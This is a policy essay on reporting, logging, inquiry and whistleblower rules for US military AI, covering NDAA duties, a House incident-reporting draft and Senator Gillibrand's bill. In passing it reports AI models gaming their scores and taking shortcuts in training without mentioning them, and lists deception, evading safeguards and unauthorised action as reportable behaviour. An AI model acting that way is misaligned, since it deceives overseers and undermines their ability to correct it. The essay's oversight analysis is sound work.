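Congress sets most of these duties in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe how it has added one reporting duty a year on autonomous weapons since the act for fiscal 2024. Two proposals from 2026 would go further:

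| Measure | What the Pentagon must tell congressional committees | When | Covers what a system did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act for fiscal 2024 | Any change to its directive on autonomous weapons | Within 30 days | No |
| Act for fiscal 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it approved or deployed, including any with waivers | Yearly until the end of 2029 | No |
| Act for fiscal 2026 | Each waiver of the directive, with the reason and expected duration | Within 30 days | No |
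| House draft for fiscal 2027 | The number of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with trends and corrections | Yearly, 2027 to 2031 | Yes |
| Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill | Each security incident or seriously worrying model behaviour | Within 7 days | Yes |

The three existing duties concern rules and permissions, so a weapon can be approved and then fail in use without triggering any of them. The directive also covers weapons but not programs such as Maven, which suggest targets to people. The House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calling this a "big change". The Senate committee's version would set detailed rules on human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology,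 as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The incident programme comes from a May subcommittee draft. It probably survived in some form in the defence bill that the House passed, because the bill's official record lists the section number that the draft had reserved for it. According to POGO, the House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the two chambers were still reconciling their texts on 6 October.

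Civilian laws require little disclosure of failures in military AI systems. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a provider also sells such a system for civilian use, the Act still covers that use. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. In June 2026, members of the House introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, which would let people report AI flaws to a civilian standards agency but would not require them to.

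### A duty to report incidents

The most detailed plan is in the House Armed Services Committee's draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. One Pentagon official would receive prompt reports of AI incidents from the whole department, look for patterns and send out warnings. The draft counts four kinds of event as incidents:

- An AI system causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
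- It operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits.
- It seriously degrades performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions.
- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The official would decide whether each incident needed a response locally, from the programme concerned or across the department. If it needed a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to write a plan and confirm that the corrections were in place before continuing to use the system. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, a note from the law firm Wiley, Brown calls the reporting programme the first of its kind.

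The Navy's May 2025 exercise would clearly have qualified, because more than a dozen boats stopped working in realistic conditions. The sailors' warning would have gone promptly to an official who could compare it with the capsizing in June and the collision in July. The public would have learned less, perhaps only that the Navy had reported three incidents with uncrewed boats, but it would not have needed a leak to learn that.

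The draft might not cover the Minab strike, because it applies to a system that "causes" harm and officials have already called the strike a human error. If Maven recommended the school because of an old label, the Pentagon could argue that the person who failed to update the label caused the deaths. Congress could avoid this argument by extending the draft to systems that may have contributed to harm.

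Opponents can fairly say that incident reports help an enemy. An enemy that uses painted patterns to confuse a recognition model may not know whether the trick works, and would find out from a prompt public report of the model's errors. Reporting also takes up the time of people who are fighting a war. If the Pentagon has to stop using an interceptor that works nine times out of ten until somebody confirms a software correction, the troops it protects could die in the meantime.

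Yearly counts largely avoid the first problem. An enemy could not learn from a total of 60 incidents across the department which trick worked, or when. Small categories would need more care, because "one incident with a drone swarm" could identify the system if the Army has only one. The Pentagon could merge such categories or publish them a year late. The draft already limits the second problem, since only incidents in the highest category require a confirmed correction before further use. But officials would choose the category themselves, so an inspector general should check a sample of their choices.

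The counts would also be easy to misread. Suppose 400 incidents happen each year, and staff report 10 percent of them in the first year and 30 percent in the third. The published number would rise from 40 to 120 even though incidents had not become more common. Publishing the number of systems in use would help, as would counting the most serious incidents separately, because staff are more likely to report those from the start.

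The draft requires an unclassified report to the defence committees, but does not itself require the Pentagon to publish it. The general law on posting reports to Congress would probably apply, but it has an exception for national security. After the removal of the test office's reports, Congress would be wise to specify a public website and a date for publication.

### What aviation does about candour

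People may say less to an investigator if their words could end their careers or appear in a newspaper. The US Air Force deals with this by running two inquiries after a serious aircraft accident.

The first is a safety investigation, which exists only to prevent another accident. Investigators can promise witnesses that the Air Force will not release their statements or use them for discipline, so a mechanic can admit to skipping a check. Investigators keep these statements and their own analysis confidential but pass on factual evidence, such as flight data and the condition of the wreckage.

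An accident investigation board then uses that evidence and interviews witnesses again, this time without confidentiality. Its report is for the public, the victims' families and the courts.

In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements from a safety inquiry. An Air Force pilot, badly injured when he ejected from a failing aircraft, had sued the makers of the ejection equipment, who then requested the investigators' records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Air Force released all of its public inquiry and part of the safety inquiry, but not the confidential statements.

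The accident report on an MQ-9 Reaper drone shows what information the public receives. The drone crashed just after taking off from Syracuse, New York, in June 2020. The pilot, flying it from the ground, meant to move the flap lever but pulled the one that cut off fuel to the engine. Nobody was hurt, and the Air Force lost an aircraft worth about $6 million. Such reports describe the sequence of events, the state of the equipment, the crew's training and the investigating board's opinion of the cause. They leave out what anyone told the safety investigators in confidence.

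The Reaper's engine worked as designed, so a report that listed only broken parts would have missed the cause. An inquiry into an AI failure would also need to examine how people used the system. If Maven showed an old label on a map that looked current, the map's design would matter as much as the model's accuracy.

The split would suit AI. Engineers could tell a safety inquiry that they had noticed a model gaming its score and had not reported it, while the public inquiry worked from the log. If the military had saved the exact model and its inputs, investigators could also rerun the failure, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft. They could change one input at a time and see which changes moved the wrong building down the list.

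The Air Force knows it needs an inquiry when an aircraft crashes, but a small bias in a targeting model gives no such clear signal. Congress would therefore need other triggers for an inquiry, such as a pattern in the incident reports or a credible allegation that an AI-assisted strike killed civilians. The inquiry may also need to look at hundreds of strikes rather than one accident.

The Air Force's accident boards also do not investigate deliberate combat strikes. Commanders appoint separate inquiries for those and have more control over publication, but they can still publish a great deal. In April 2016, Central Command released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages on an American gunship's attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which had killed 42 people. The report showed that the aircraft's targeting system had first directed the crew to an open field, and that the crew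 had then picked out the hospital because it resembled the description of their target. Central Command released the report less than seven months after the attack, and the Pentagon has had longer than that to publish its account of Minab.

The main drawback of the two-track system is that the most honest explanation may stay secret. An accident board could blame an operator because it never heard an engineer's confidential admission. This drawback seems acceptable as long as the confidential inquiry must hand over every log and test result. Otherwise, officials could hide evidence by giving it to that inquiry first.

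### Logs that last as long as an inquiry

Either kind of inquiry needs records. The House draft would direct the Pentagon to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" in its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June 2026, is firmer. Before the military could use AI to support lethal targeting, a very senior official would have to confirm, among other things, that it kept logs and records good enough for oversight and investigation.

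Neither passage specifies how long the military must keep the logs. The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk civilian systems to be kept for at least six months. A log from Minab kept for only six months would have been deleted at the end of August 2026, when the official findings were still unpublished. GAO began its review of TRW's software three years after the flight test. Keeping logs for five years would cover most of the inquiries described here, if an allegation of civilian deaths stopped any deletion until the case was closed.

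Such a log could fit on a few dozen ordinary hard drives. If a targeting system made 5,000 recommendations a day and the log saved 20 megabytes for each, including the image, the model's version, the warnings on the screen and the user's response, it would grow by 100 gigabytes a day, or about 180 terabytes in five years. Saving every hour of drone video would take far more space, but the log could refer to a separate video archive if the military kept both for the same length of time.

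A complete log would have helped most in the Minab case and after the boat collision of July 2025.

Commanders may have good reasons to dislike recorders, as they did with the Patriot in 1991. A log of proposed targets would be valuable to a spy, and an enemy might recover one from a crashed drone. But the military can test a recorder along with the weapon and encrypt its data. If a small attack drone has no room for a full recorder, its operators could still keep a record of its software and settings at the launch site. The log would remain classified, but the public would benefit because an inquiry could use it to reach conclusions and publish a summary of them.

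Companies may object as well. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself can get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. The House draft calls for "timely access" to logs and model information, but a related dispute suggests that this access will be difficult to get. Both chambers' bills would give the government broad rights to contractors' technical data by default, and the Chamber of Commerce opposes this because companies would have to prove any claim to stricter protection. The Chamber's objection is reasonable for designs that a company developed with its own money. But investigators can read a log without owning the design, and a contract can give them that right in advance.

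### Test reports that stay online

The law already requires the Pentagon test office to give Congress an unrestricted version of its annual report. Congress could also require the office to keep every unrestricted report on a public website. It could require a short entry on each AI component, stating what it does, how testers evaluated it, how often it was wrong and whether the developers have changed it since.

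Readers of the entry on the Army's drone swarm could not tell whether the software or the aircraft was immature. A rule requiring the Pentagon either to name the software or to state that it had withheld the answer would have made the entry more useful.

Publishing test results is more dangerous than publishing incident counts, because a good test report identifies the conditions in which a system fails. Suppose a recognition program misses 18 of 200 vehicles in the open and 90 of 200 under camouflage nets. An enemy who read this would know to use nets. The public report could instead give only the overall result, 108 of 400 vehicles missed, or 27 percent, with the breakdown kept in the classified version.

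A program's published error rate can mislead because testers can lower it by making the test easier. Testing the same program on 350 vehicles in the open and 50 under nets, for example, would produce an error rate of only 13.5 percent. Cleared congressional staff would therefore need to see the mix of test conditions. The office could also publish the full breakdown a few years later, once the military had retired that version of the model.

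A duty to publish results does not require anyone to delay a weapon. Testing can cause delay, but the law already requires it for many weapons. Pentagon leaders might still object that a yearly report is too slow for AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth argued in his January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His argument deserves weight in a war in which both sides change their drones every few weeks, because troops can die while they wait for better drones.

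Reports could still be out of date by the time they were published. Another part of the House draft aims to put new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It would also create a registry of each model's versions, performance and security status. If this registry also covered targeting systems, the test office could publish a summary from it every few months.

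The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but the assessment may miss some of the most important systems. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, which would exclude a targeting program used by 50 analysts.

The test office would need enough staff for the extra work. The same act requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published a letter arguing that GAO's findings show the secretary is not meeting this requirement.

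### Protection for people who report problems

The House draft would let troops, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors report AI incidents through a protected process. It would bar the Pentagon from punishing anyone merely for reporting in good faith.

This might not have helped Nira Schwartz much, because her employer, not the Pentagon, fired her. The draft forbids retaliation "by the Department" but does not mention retaliation by a company. Another federal law already protects employees of defence contractors who report legal violations, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer who suspected that a model scored well only because of a flaw in the test might not know whether that law would protect them if they reported it.

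That law also excludes disclosures about work for intelligence agencies, including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven. Employees of its contractors have to rely on separate protections, which the executive branch enforces and which give them no comparable right to sue.

Staff at AI companies are in a similar position. Senator Charles Grassley, who had supported Schwartz, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who tell their managers, a regulator or Congress about AI dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The bill fits military AI better than California's law, which protects some employees of large developers but focuses on catastrophic risks.

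Hegseth's worry about abuse of the complaints system also applies to reports about AI systems, since a false one could stop a useful weapon or damage a rival company. The remedy is a quick technical check, ideally of the system's log, which does not require the reporter's name. The House draft should therefore include a promise of anonymity, which it now lacks.

Protected reports go to people with clearances, so they reveal no secrets to an enemy but also don't directly inform the public. If the responsible official ignores a report, Congress could let the person who made it take it to the defence committees after, say, 90 days. Congress could also require the Pentagon to publish the number of unresolved reports. Insiders can also sue under the False Claims Act, but a court can dismiss the case if the government claims state secrets.

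### Duties on companies whose models run on classified networks

Gillibrand's bill would make developers of the most capable models report problems as a condition of their contracts. They would have 72 hours to report thefts, attacks by foreign adversaries or tampering, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or "materially concerning model behavior". Such behavior includes deception, evading safeguards and acting without authorisation, unless the company had already told the Pentagon about it. The defense secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees, so Congress could hear about a deceptive model within two weeks of its developer noticing the problem.

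In Google's training run, a model took more shortcuts without mentioning them. Under this proposal, if a company saw such behaviour in a model that it also supplied for classified work, the people using it for intelligence would learn of it quickly and could check their own logs.

The bill would probably not have helped anyone find out whether Claude had a part in the Minab strike, because a company cannot report on activity it cannot see. The Pentagon would have to inform the developer instead, for example by telling a few cleared employees when its model misbehaved on a classified network, so that they could look for the cause. The bill's reporting section does not require this. It also lets the defense secretary designate which models are covered, and its definition is aimed at large general-purpose models, so it could exclude a specialised program that recognises vehicles in drone images.

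Developers might respond to a reporting duty by looking less hard for bad behaviour, since they would not have to report what they had never discovered. They might also fear for their contracts, especially after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. When the Chamber of Commerce objected to limits on share buybacks in October, it warned that "punitive strings" would drive companies away from defence work. Many companies would probably feel the same about having to report their own products' faults.

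Gillibrand's bill partly addresses this by requiring guidance with examples of reportable behaviour. It would work better if the contract also specified a minimum set of tests, so that a company could not avoid finding problems by not testing for them, and if a company could not lose its contract solely for reporting a problem promptly. The bill protects trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities, and it does not require any public report. Congress could add the cases that companies report to the yearly incident counts, which would show how often developers had found serious problems without revealing the model or the mission.
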